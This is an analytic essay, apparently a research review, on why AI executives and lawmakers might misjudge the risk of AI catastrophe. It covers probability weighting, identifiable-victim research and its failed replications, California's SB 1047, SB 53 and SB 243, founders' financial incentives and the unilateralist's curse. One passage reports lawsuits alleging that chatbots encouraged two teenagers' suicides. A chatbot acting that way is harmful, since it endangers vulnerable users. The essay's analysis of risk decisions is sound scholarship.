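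Elga and colleagues also fitted a simple model to both sets of allocations. By its estimates, participants were about 80% as sensitive as they should have been to how much good the money would do, but only about 27% as sensitive to how poor the chance of survival already was. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Telling participants how many times greater each chance of survival would be if that risk got the whole budget didn't help either. In that version 59% failed an attention check, and those who passed still allocated the money badly. Elga and colleagues suggest having people choose between complete budgets, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk.

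The mistake probably matters less for AI than these results suggest, because the experiment included survival chances as low as 1%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI and an independent 5% chance that someone uses it to cause human extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 76%. Cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.95 points, while cutting the smaller risk by one point raises it by 0.80. A board that ignored the product rule would usually lose less than one that misjudged which danger its money could reduce. Elga and colleagues tested only members of the public and say someone should repeat the work with policymakers.

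### Leaders who say 10% to 25%

Some AI leaders put the chance of a catastrophe between 10% and 25%. The curve for losses gives those odds weights of 17% to 29%, so it predicts slightly too much caution. If these leaders do too little about the risk, the usual overweighting of small chances cannot be the reason. When gamma is 2, someone who states a 10% risk and goes ahead only for extra consumption is acting as if the risk were below 4.9%, which is less than a third of the 17% weight the curve predicts.

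The misweighting claim could still be true in one form. Leaders may state one probability but act on a much lower one that reflects years of releases without a catastrophe. To test this, researchers could follow leaders whose stated estimates change. If a leader's estimate rises from 10% to 25% and the leader changes neither the release schedule nor the safety budget, the leader is probably not acting on the stated estimate. But this wouldn't prove that the years without a catastrophe had lowered the weight the leader gives the risk. The leader might never have believed the stated estimate, or might expect a personal gain large enough to justify either risk.

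Executives' and officials' confidence in their own field could also affect which risks they accept. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer to bet on something they know about than on a chance event with the same odds. A company head might accept a 10% risk that depends on the company's own engineers and refuse the same risk from a lottery.

Prospect theory, which includes the weighting curve, offers another possible explanation for going ahead. People often gamble to escape a certain loss, and a company head may see falling behind a rival as a certain loss. But the choice also depends on the odds. Tversky and Kahneman's students mostly preferred the gamble when the chance of the larger loss was 50% or more, and mostly accepted the certain loss when it was 10% or less. At 25% they were nearly neutral, treating the chance of losing $100 like a certain loss of $23.50. So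 when the chance of the larger loss is between 10% and 25%, a fear of certain defeat gives little reason to expect recklessness.

The claim that leaders give the risk the wrong weight is more plausible for those who put it at 1% or less. The formula is unreliable at such low probabilities, and some people in the insurance experiments paid nothing for coverage. Treating a 1% risk as zero would be a serious mistake, because in Jones's main case even a risk that small justifies heavy spending on safety.

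## Identifiable victims: a named person against a statistical population

A regulator could correctly estimate the probability and death toll of an AI catastrophe and still do little about it, because nobody can say who would die. The economist Thomas Schelling described the general problem in 1968. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers will send money to save her. But hardly anyone will give money if the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more patients to die. Schelling called the girl's life an individual life and the patients' lives statistical ones. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) gives the real case of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in donations. The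 paper argues that similar sums spent on preventive health care could have saved hundreds of children.

Schelling did not think this was irrational. An article quoted on Econlib recounts his observation that communities spend millions to rescue somebody trapped in a mine but won't pay $200,000 for a guardrail that would save one life a year on average. In his view the community is buying two different things, since abandoning a known person in distress is much harder to bear than running a small risk on the road. His argument is a fair defence of rescuing the miner but a weak one for leaving out the guardrail. Whether the preference is defensible also depends on its cause. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that if people favour a known victim only because they have read more about her, then who gets help depends on media coverage.

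### Three effects in one rescue

Jessica was a particular child, she was alone, and saving her meant saving everyone in the well. Researchers have often run these features together, but each could produce an effect of its own:

- identification: people give more to a victim who has already been determined than to one who has not
- singularity: people give more to one victim than to several with the same need
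- proportion: people give more when their help saves a larger share of those in danger

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more to an identified victim even if they never learn who the victim is. They gave 76 students $10 each, then had half of them draw a card that took the money away. Each student who had kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and the others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

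The same researchers then asked 234 people around Pittsburgh to donate some of a $5 payment towards a house for a poor family. Everyone read descriptions of the same four families. Donors gave an average of $2.93 if their letter said that the charity had already chosen one of the families, without saying which, and $2.33 if it said that the charity would choose later. The difference was only just statistically significant.

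In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) studied whether giving depends on there being one victim or several. They asked 247 Israeli students how much they would give towards a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. In both cases the drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) and would save all the children or none, which kept the proportion saved constant.

| What students knew about the victims | Average offer for one child (shekels) | Average offer for eight children (shekels) |
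|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the children made a difference only when there was one child. Even then, the difference from giving no information about the child was significant only with a photograph. When 78 other students could give away real money, they gave an average of 6.37 shekels to a single pictured child and 3.22 to a pictured group of eight. Each figure in the table is based on only about 30 students, and the offers varied widely.

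The best-known experiments combine several of these differences. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, gave people $5 and a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and another had statistics on the millions of Africans short of food. People donated $2.38 on average for Rokia and $1.14 in response to the statistics. When the letter contained both, they donated $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average donation by about 40%.

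Small and colleagues also told some people about the effect before asking for money. This cut the average gift to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but barely changed the gift to the statistical victims ($1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it). The gap narrowed mainly because people gave less to the girl. If officials respond the same way, a briefing on this bias would not make them care more about future victims of AI.

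The proportion of a group that can be saved seems to matter even when no victim is named. Jenni and Loewenstein tested the possible causes of the identifiable victim effect separately and found strong support only for this proportion. The refugee-camp experiments showed the same pattern. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, found it again with medical projects. People rated a project that would treat all six patients in need at 79 out of 100, while others rated one that would treat six out of 100 patients at 44. A project treating four out of four was rated 73. But when people had to choose between treating four out of four and six out of 100, only 46% chose the four, so direct comparison can remove much of the error.

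### What survived replication

Studies since 2010 have found a much weaker effect than the earlier research, which could have seemed settled at the time. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) summarise the evidence in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means that identification explains about a quarter of 1% of the differences in how much people help. One of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same results, found signs that journals had favoured positive findings, and corrected the average correlation to 0.002.

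Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Rokia and the statistics. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* lists this replication as failed, with an estimated effect of zero and an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in donations. The original result also has other explanations. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) note in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that Rokia's letter, unlike the letter with the statistics, had a picture, told a story, concerned only a child, and explained how the money would help her. In two experiments of their own, with about 2,000 Americans in total, they found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many.

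Majumder and colleagues repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. Out of an imaginary $5, people offered $2.75 to a single identified child and $2.85 to a single unidentified one. They offered $2.72 to a group of eight identified children and $2.70 to eight unidentified ones. The replication is weakened by its use of distorted photographs of the children, which the original researchers had advised against because the effect in their work had depended on the photograph. But Majumder and colleagues also list about a dozen other recent studies with weak, mixed or null results, and poor photographs can't explain them all.

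However, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less as the group of victims gets larger. If journals favoured positive results in this field too, its estimate of that effect is also too high. Lee and Feeley found the identification effect most reliable when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who lived in poverty and was not to blame for it. An effect that depends on so many conditions is a poor basis for predicting what a chief executive will do about a new technology.

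The proportion effect and the preference for people who need help now both look much stronger than the identifiable victim effect. Erlandsson found that people preferred saving fewer patients today to saving more a year later, but did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones. This suggests that concern about an AI catastrophe may be weakened more by its being in the future than by its victims being unnamed.

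### When the victims are everyone

If AI causes human extinction, everyone alive at the time will die, including the company head who launched it and their children. These victims are already determined in the sense that Small and Loewenstein tested, even though the event is uncertain. A common explanation for the neglect of AI risk, that a future catastrophe has no identifiable victims, applies instead to a disaster that would kill a million people at random, because nobody knows in advance which million. The identification effect, if it exists, should therefore make extinction more troubling than the random disaster.

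Parents can discuss human extinction calmly, perhaps because, as Yudkowsky suggested, the phrase "extinction of humanity" doesn't make them think of their own families. Researchers could test this by telling some executives that a launch has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and others that it has a 10% chance of killing their children along with everyone else. Both groups would face the same risk, so if the second group chose to delay the launch longer, the first had probably failed to connect the danger with people they love.

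Relatives probably matter in such choices. When Erlandsson asked people whom to treat, 86% chose three relatives over three strangers, and 70% chose one relative over three strangers. Preventing extinction does not require this choice, because protecting one's own children from it also protects everyone else's. Favouritism towards relatives usually disadvantages strangers, but in this case it would help them.

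The proportion effect also predicts more concern about extinction than about other disasters. Jenni and Loewenstein describe a continuum from a small risk spread across a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. Where an AI catastrophe falls on it depends on which proportion people consider. The catastrophe would kill 100% of the group if it happened, which places it with the child in the well at the certain-death end. But if people consider the risk beforehand, each person faces perhaps a 10% chance of death, which is much nearer the other end.

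Judging by proportion could also lead a worried board to choose the wrong safety measure. Suppose one measure cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, and another eliminates a separate 0.1% risk of extinction. The first would save 80 million lives on average and the second 8 million, but the board might prefer the second because it eliminates an entire risk.

The singularity effect, the tendency to feel more for a single victim than for a group, points the other way, because no group of victims is larger than all of humanity. If donors do feel less for eight children than for one, eight billion people should arouse very little sympathy. This overlaps with the way concern levels off as the number of victims grows, and it could leave a company head indifferent to the world but not to their own child.

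### Two boys and three California bills

California legislators have had to deal with both named and statistical victims. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. State senator Steve Padilla cited such deaths when promoting SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. Padilla argued that technology companies have an incentive to hold children's attention at the expense of their real-life relationships.

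Another state senator, Scott Wiener, was trying to protect people nobody could name. His bill, SB 1047, concerned disasters that the most advanced AI models might cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Wiener argued that lawmakers had waited too long to deal with the harms of earlier technologies and should act on foreseeable risks this time. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Wiener introduced a milder one, SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

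| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | February 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Governor's decision | vetoed 29 September 2024 | signed 29 September 2025 | signed 13 October 2025 |
| Main duties on companies | take reasonable care to prevent mass harm; be able to shut a model down; hire outside auditors | publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; report serious safety incidents | keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
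| Who can sue over a breach of these duties | the state's attorney general | the state's attorney general | people injured by the breach |

At first sight, this fits the identifiable victim effect quite well. SB 243, the bill associated with named children, became law in under nine months. It requires companies to change how their chatbots behave and lets injured people claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Protection for unnamed future victims took nearly 20 months and two attempts. The resulting law mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, and doesn't require them to keep the risk of a catastrophe below any particular level.

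But the order of events does not fit this explanation well. The legislature passed SB 1047 before Garcia's lawsuit had made her son's name widely known, so most lawmakers were willing to impose strict duties to protect statistical victims. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and he signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243.

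Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243, although the same deaths were an argument for both. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom said that it might amount to a total ban on minors using such products. Of the four bills, he signed one and vetoed one for each kind of victim, and both times he vetoed the one that would have restricted companies more.

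The two boys also differ from the victims in Schelling's example because no law could save them. SB 243 protects other children, whom nobody can name in advance, so its beneficiaries are as statistical as the patients in Massachusetts. The deaths gave lawmakers a vivid example and some evidence that the danger was real. Officials who respond to that may be learning from events, or may be reacting to what an accident seems to reveal, as people did after Three Mile Island. The lawsuits also named particular companies. In another study by Small and Loewenstein, people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one and punished them more, so officials could be responding as much to the defendants as to the victims.

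Four bills are too few to separate the effect of a name from the many other possible causes of even a clear difference between them. The chatbot deaths had already happened, the victims were children, and a reminder every three hours costs a company far less than an outside audit. Industry opposition, the lawsuits and the experts' report may also have affected the outcome, and one governor made all four decisions.

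Laboratory studies don't establish how lawmakers would respond either, because most measure donations. Hart and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people supported welfare and climate policies more after reading about many victims than about one, the reverse of the usual result for donations. One reason may be that a story about a single poor person can lead readers to blame that person. A better test would give legislators the same AI bill and estimate of lives saved, and vary only whether the accompanying memo names someone who has died.

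## One's own death and one's own gain

A company head's self-preservation is a weak protection for everyone else, even without any bias. It seems natural to look for a psychological explanation if company heads aren't careful, since human extinction would kill them too, but they may take the risk without being biased.

### One life in eight billion

Suppose a project would add 1 in 1,000 to the chance that AI kills everyone. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the company head's own expected loss is $10,000. If all 8 billion people value their lives alike, the expected loss to the world is $80 trillion. A selfish person has reason to go ahead for any gain above $10,000, even if they fear death as much as anybody, because their own life is only one eight-billionth of what is at stake. Someone who valued 100 relatives and friends as much as themselves would still put the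 loss at only about $1 million.

The private figure is higher for richer people, because they will pay more for safety. This is why the US Department of Transportation adjusts its value of a statistical life for growth in real income. If a very rich person would pay a thousand times more than average, they would pay $10 million to avoid the added risk. For a company head who consumes $4 million a year and has 40 years left, Jones's utility scale gives $1.7 million if gamma is 1 and $66 million if gamma is 2. At $66 million, they should be willing to give up 41% of their consumption for life to avoid the added risk. Someone who would give up a $20 billion fortune to avoid it would still be counting only one four-thousandth of the total loss.

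People sometimes put a far higher price on their own death. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Chanel and Chichilnisky, in which subjects considered an offer of $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was deadly. About half refused, although at a VSL of $10 million the risk is worth one cent. Taken literally, those who refused valued their lives at more than $220 trillion. They presumably still cross roads, so they can't usually value their lives this way. But their refusal does suggest that fear of death can powerfully restrain someone who pictures the choice as swallowing poison. Approving a new product probably doesn't feel like that, even if the product is a million times more dangerous.

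### What the founders of Anthropic own

Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 gives an idea of how much AI executives can gain. Each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares afterwards, worth some $20 billion at the next day's price of $85 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). The Amodei siblings, who run the company, had each been worth just over $14 billion before the sale (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). In its filing, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

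A decision that raised the share price by 1% would add about $200 million to each founder's holding, or 20 times the $10 million private loss. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledge isn't legally binding. If they honor it, each would still personally gain about $40 million. They may also care a great deal about the causes that would receive the rest, in which case the pledge doesn't weaken the incentive much.

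For someone who already consumes a hundred times the average, extra consumption alone wouldn't justify the project, because the added risk is twice the 0.05% cutoff that Jones's formula gives when gamma is 2. They would need another reason, such as influence, reputation, a longer life or the hope of doing good. Influence may matter particularly, since Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes.

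For ordinary employees, the money itself can be a strong reason to accept the risk. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic employees' options and other share awards were worth over $270 billion at the close of the first day of trading, and cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each. On Jones's scale, moving from average consumption to ten times the average raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 6.9, which would justify a 13% risk of immediate death to a selfish person. An engineer who is not yet rich may therefore have a stronger selfish reason to keep quiet about a danger than the founder has to ignore it.

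### "Someone else will build it"

A company head who is 90% sure that a rival would run the same project anyway will think that going ahead adds only 1 in 10,000 to the risk, which reduces their own expected loss from $10,000 to $1,000. If they are 99% sure, it falls to $100. Their private gain does not shrink in the same way, because the rival gets the money if they stop.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) sets out this argument together with the one about external costs, and concludes that knowing about the danger would probably not remove the incentive to deploy. In one example, a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity, but cancelling would badly damage their career. If cancelling would end their career, they should do it only if they value humanity's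 future more than 100 times as much as the career. Many people who sincerely care about humanity may not value its future that highly.

AI Impacts also assumes that, in many scenarios, the catastrophe would come decades after the decision, leaving plenty of time to enjoy the gains. That assumption was easier to defend in 2022. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe would come within a few years has less reason to want the money, though the difference is tiny if the risk is 1 in 1,000.

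The belief about rivals can be true for each company and still lead to a result that none of them wants. Suppose ten companies each have a project that adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk, and each project would earn its head $50,000 (a small sum, to match a VSL of $10 million). Each project adds $10,000 to its head's own expected loss, so each head gains $40,000 by going ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten go ahead, each head earns $50,000 and bears an expected loss of $100,000. They would all be better off if none did, so they could all want an agreement that stops every project, even if they cared only about themselves.

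Someone who believes their own system is safer than the rival's can go further and argue that if the rival's would add a risk of 2 in 1,000 and theirs would replace it, going ahead makes everyone safer, themselves included. This argument holds only if the new system does replace the rival's. If the rival responds by hurrying to release its own system as well, everyone faces both risks.

### One's own risk and everyone's

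People might also underestimate the risk because it is their own. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of 42 life events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that some of it may be a statistical illusion. If one student in 20 will get a disease, and everyone knows who, 19 of the 20 are right to call their own risk below average.

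This kind of optimism doesn't apply directly to extinction, because nobody can be safer than their neighbours from an event that kills everyone. But an executive might still expect a rival's system to escape control and their own to stay under control, just as people expect divorce to happen to other couples.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a different kind of optimism, the belief that somebody will find a way to avoid a danger without sacrifice. It argues that this belief could make officials too comfortable investing billions in experiments with unresolved risks. A legal scholar inferred this from general research on bias, without measuring what officials believe.

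An illusion of control may add to the optimism. In an experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their own ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although choosing a ticket can't improve its chances. An executive does affect the odds of a catastrophe, but may feel just as confident about what they can't affect. If the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, executives who overestimate their control will think it less likely than it is.

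Warnings may also fail to make the risk feel personal. Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook reported in 1984 that news changed people's judgments of how serious a risk was for society more than their judgments of their own risk. This is often sensible. A report about burglaries in another city is evidence about the country and says little about the reader's street. For extinction, however, the two judgments can't properly come apart. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years must put their own chance of dying from AI in that period at nearly 10% or more. (It could be slightly less only because they might die of something else first.)

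Researchers could test for bias here without knowing the true risk. They could ask executives and officials for the chance that AI kills everyone by a certain date, and later, among questions about cancer and car accidents, for the chance that AI kills them by that date. If many gave a much lower answer to the second question, they would be treating extinction as something that happens to society but not to them.

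### Conclusions that suit the decider

Motivated reasoning means accepting weak evidence for a conclusion one wants and demanding strong evidence against it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains how this could affect physicists assessing fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A physicist who opposed the experiment had nothing to gain. If it never ran, nobody could prove the objector right, and if it ran safely, the objector would look foolish. A physicist could benefit only by supporting a collider that turned out to be safe. The collider has since run for years without harm, so people with an interest in an answer can still be right.

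An AI executive faces much the same outcomes, except that the good one also brings a fortune. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats such incentives as part of the explanation but gives more weight to optimism, habit and a tendency to talk about extinction without feeling that it is real. It also points out that inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead that he insisted was safe. These cases show that fear of death does not always keep an inventor careful, but not how often it fails to, because nobody collects stories about inventors who took precautions and lived.

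Its example of habit is better documented. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. Anaesthetists studied the problem extensively, but the rate looked low to them compared with the rate of surgical complications. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut deaths about a hundredfold. This is evidence that professionals get used to a risk, but the anaesthetists were risking their patients' lives, so it doesn't show that professionals get used to a risk of their own death.

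The supplement also suggests that the people who took the danger most seriously did not found AI companies. If so, the industry could be too optimistic even if nobody in it is deceiving themselves. Suppose a thousand people honestly estimate the risk, some too high and some too low, and only those with the lowest estimates start companies. The founders' average estimate will be too low, even if the average of the whole thousand is right.

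Neither explanation easily accounts for leaders who openly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, since someone who wanted to believe that AI was safe would presumably choose a lower number. Motivated reasoning could instead affect what they believe about rivals. A person can admit to a 10% risk and still feel blameless if they believe a rival would certainly build the same system. That belief is as convenient as believing that AI is safe, but it is much harder to check and sounds less like wishful thinking.

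### When one person can decide for all

Even people with nothing to gain at others' expense may act too readily. In 2017, one team's synthesis of the horsepox virus became public, although other scientists might have kept such work private because it could help someone make a weapon. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several well-meaning people can take an action, it will happen once the most optimistic of them approves, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

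*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information. Participants often imposed events that looked only slightly better than the alternative, and gave too little weight to what others might know.

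In one experiment, groups played a game in which a prize was equally likely to be in box A or box B. A group opened A unless at least one member insisted on B, and its members won or lost together. Each member had a private clue that was between 51% and 100% reliable. In *Unilateralist*, a computer model of this game, Baldava approximates the participants' behaviour as insisting on B once they were about 76% sure the prize was there. Participants needed hardly any more confidence in a group of 40 than in a group of three. The next table uses the model's rules to calculate how often somebody would insist on B when the prize was in A.

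| People who can insist on B | Confidence they should require | Wrong choice if all act at 76% | Wrong choice if all act at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 12 | 91% | 52% | 10% |
| 40 | 97% | 92% | 5% |

With three people, 76% is almost exactly right. With twelve, the number of companies that published or updated plans for managing AI risk in 2025, it leads to the wrong choice about half the time. The analogy overstates the problem somewhat, because the clues in the game are independent, while AI companies read much of the same research and are more likely to be wrong together. But the companies don't win or lose together, and the first to launch may make a great deal of money.

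Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable, because they don't want to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. This caution reduced the number who acted too readily when only a few people could impose the event and knew that the stakes were high. The heads of the leading AI companies seem to be in that position, so they may be more careful than the results for large groups suggest.

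Sharing a decision can remove this restraint. In an experiment by the economist Ernesto Reuben and co-authors, people sent more antisocial messages when they had a partner. Participants felt less guilty about such behaviour and considered it more acceptable, but only if the partner actively took part in the decision. A company head whose board votes for a risky launch may also feel less responsible than one who decides alone. This is only a plausible extension of the result, because the messages could not kill the sender or anyone else.

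### Do reminders of death change people's choices?

According to some accounts, ambitious people are driven mainly by fear of death. In terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people protect themselves from the thought of dying by defending their culture's values and by belonging to something that will outlast them. This is an appealing explanation of why a founder would want to build the most important technology in history. Such a founder might accept a high risk of dying in order to feel that part of them will live on.

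The evidence for the theory used to look strong. One review of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted responses. In a typical experiment from 1994, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat that experiment in 21 American laboratories with over 2,200 participants. About half the laboratories worked from the published method alone, and the rest followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with advice from several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. The average difference across all the laboratories was 0.07 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. One of the original researchers had objected that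 the laboratories were collecting data around the 2016 presidential election, when Americans may have reacted unusually to essays about their country.

An unusual election can't explain the other failed replications. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report five more. In the first of these, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, and their later judgments did not differ significantly from those of 41 people who wrote about dental pain. The groups were small, but the study gives no sign that thinking about extinction makes people defend their values.

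Studies support the theory's claim that reminders of death bring death to mind, but researchers can't reliably show that these reminders then change what people value. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested more than 3,400 people in 22 laboratories. Those who had just written about their own death were more likely to complete word fragments with words about death, for example turning COFF__ into "coffin" rather than "coffee". The effect was stronger immediately afterwards than after a delay, the opposite of what most supporters of the theory expect.

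There is also no good evidence that reminders of death make people take more risks. An American study found that after reading a fake news story about rising violence, people who grew up wealthy took fewer financial risks and people who grew up poor took more. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* (Pepper, Corby and colleagues, 2017) reports three repeats of this study with British participants. The pattern did not appear in any of them, or when their results were combined. In the third, people who said the story made the world seem unsafe were less willing to take risks, but this came from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

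The failed replications undermine the claim that an unspoken fear of death pushes leaders towards building dangerous AI. Executives may still fear death, and people avoid things they think will kill them whether or not terror management theory is correct.

### The hope of living longer

A leader might instead accept the risk deliberately, because AI could cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. By Bostrom's reasoning, this hope should matter most to old people. If AI would add 20 years to a person's life, someone expecting to live 40 more years could accept up to a 33% risk of being killed by it without lowering their life expectancy, while someone expecting ten more could accept up to 67%.

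In Jones's model, wealth hardly changes how much risk a longer life justifies, although people often assume it does. Rich people may even have more to lose, since they tend to live longer already.

Jones and Bostrom calculated what a selfish person should do, but neither tested whether anyone does it. Pepper and colleagues varied reminders of death and offered money, so they did not test it either. General surveys suggest that age may instead make people more cautious. In a 2011 study of about 22,000 Germans, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found that older people described themselves as less willing to take risks. This is a reason to doubt that an older minister will be more reckless than a younger one, though the prospect of extra decades of life, which the survey did not offer, might change people's minds.

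Age alone does not show whether someone accepts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the hope of living longer. Huamani gives Dario Amodei's age as 43 and Daniela Amodei's as 39, so both would ordinarily expect to live for several more decades, but they could still hope to live for centuries or want treatments for an ageing parent. A direct test would describe the same AI launch, with the same risk of extinction, to executives of different ages, but tell only half of them that trials would delay any life-extending treatment by 50 years. If that half accepted as much risk as the others, the hope of living longer would not be what persuades them.

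## Whether executives and officials show the same patterns

Most of the people in these experiments were students or volunteers. The executives who approve AI models and the officials who write laws about them might judge risks better than these subjects did, or might judge them worse if overconfident people are more likely to reach senior positions.

Researchers have tested people in power on only some of the four findings. The best evidence is for scope insensitivity, which senior American officials show about as strongly as the public does. The evidence on probability weighting is indirect. Managers pay little attention to stated probabilities, and bankers treat gains and losses much as students do, but neither result shows how people in power weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. None of the experiments below tested dread or the identifiable victim effect, and none studied the heads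 of AI companies.

### Officials and programmes 1,000 times as effective

Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, asked 191 US federal employees what government programmes were worth. The employees came from 22 agencies, and all worked with evidence about programmes. Their most common grade was one below the top of the general pay scale. Each read descriptions of six invented programmes, such as one to care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and chose the most their department should pay for each one, from a list that ran from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

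The descriptions varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement. The total benefit is the product of these three, and it differed by a factor of up to 1,000 between versions of the same programme.

Toma and Bell measured how steeply the officials' valuations rose with the benefit. They used an elasticity, which works like the exponent b for death tolls, so an elasticity of 1 means that valuations rise in proportion to the benefit. They ran a similar experiment with 500 members of the American public.

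| If this grows 1,000-fold | Officials' exponent | Officials' valuation grows | Public's exponent | Public's valuation grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 0.33 | 10 times | 0.21 | 4 times |
| Number of people reached | 0.24 | 5 times | 0.32 | 9 times |
| How long the effects last | 0.58 | 55 times | 0.26 | 6 times |

The officials were more sensitive than the public to the total benefit, but the difference is not statistically significant. If anything, they were less sensitive than the public to the number of people reached, which matters most for comparing disasters. With an exponent of 0.24, the death of everyone would seem only about nine times as bad as a million deaths. This is again an extrapolation, because the officials valued services rather than lives lost, and none of the programmes they were shown reached eight billion people.

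At least part of the insensitivity seems to come from difficulty with the sums, because the officials' answers changed when Toma and Bell made the arithmetic easier. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the exponent by 0.26, and a calculator that converted each possible cost into a yearly cost per person raised it by 0.20. An official could have sensible reasons to answer this way besides a limited budget, since launching a programme may help a career whatever its size. But the officials could have worked out the calculator's figures from the description, so someone with a settled preference for small programmes had no reason to change their mind.

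Both aids worked mainly by making officials offer less for weak programmes. Officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive when they valued the next programme without one. Seeing two versions together helped officials notice which was better much more than it helped them judge by how much. An official who compared a catastrophe with extinction on one page might similarly see that extinction is worse without recognising how much worse.

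Officials varied widely around this average. The most sensitive quarter valued programmes roughly in proportion to their benefit, while the least sensitive quarter gave nearly the same value to a programme 1,000 times as effective. Sorting people by only six answers exaggerates such differences, but some of the variation is probably real. Officials were more sensitive when they read about programmes in their own policy area, while seniority made no clear difference. This suggests that a minister who has just taken responsibility for AI may respond less to the numbers than someone far more junior who has worked on it for years.

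Only 13% of the officials whom Toma and Bell invited completed the survey, and many had shown an interest in evidence by attending workshops on it. Officials in general may be less sensitive than this group to how many people a programme helps. But real funding decisions can take months and involve colleagues who may notice that one programme helps far more people than another.

### Managers who take risks but do not gamble

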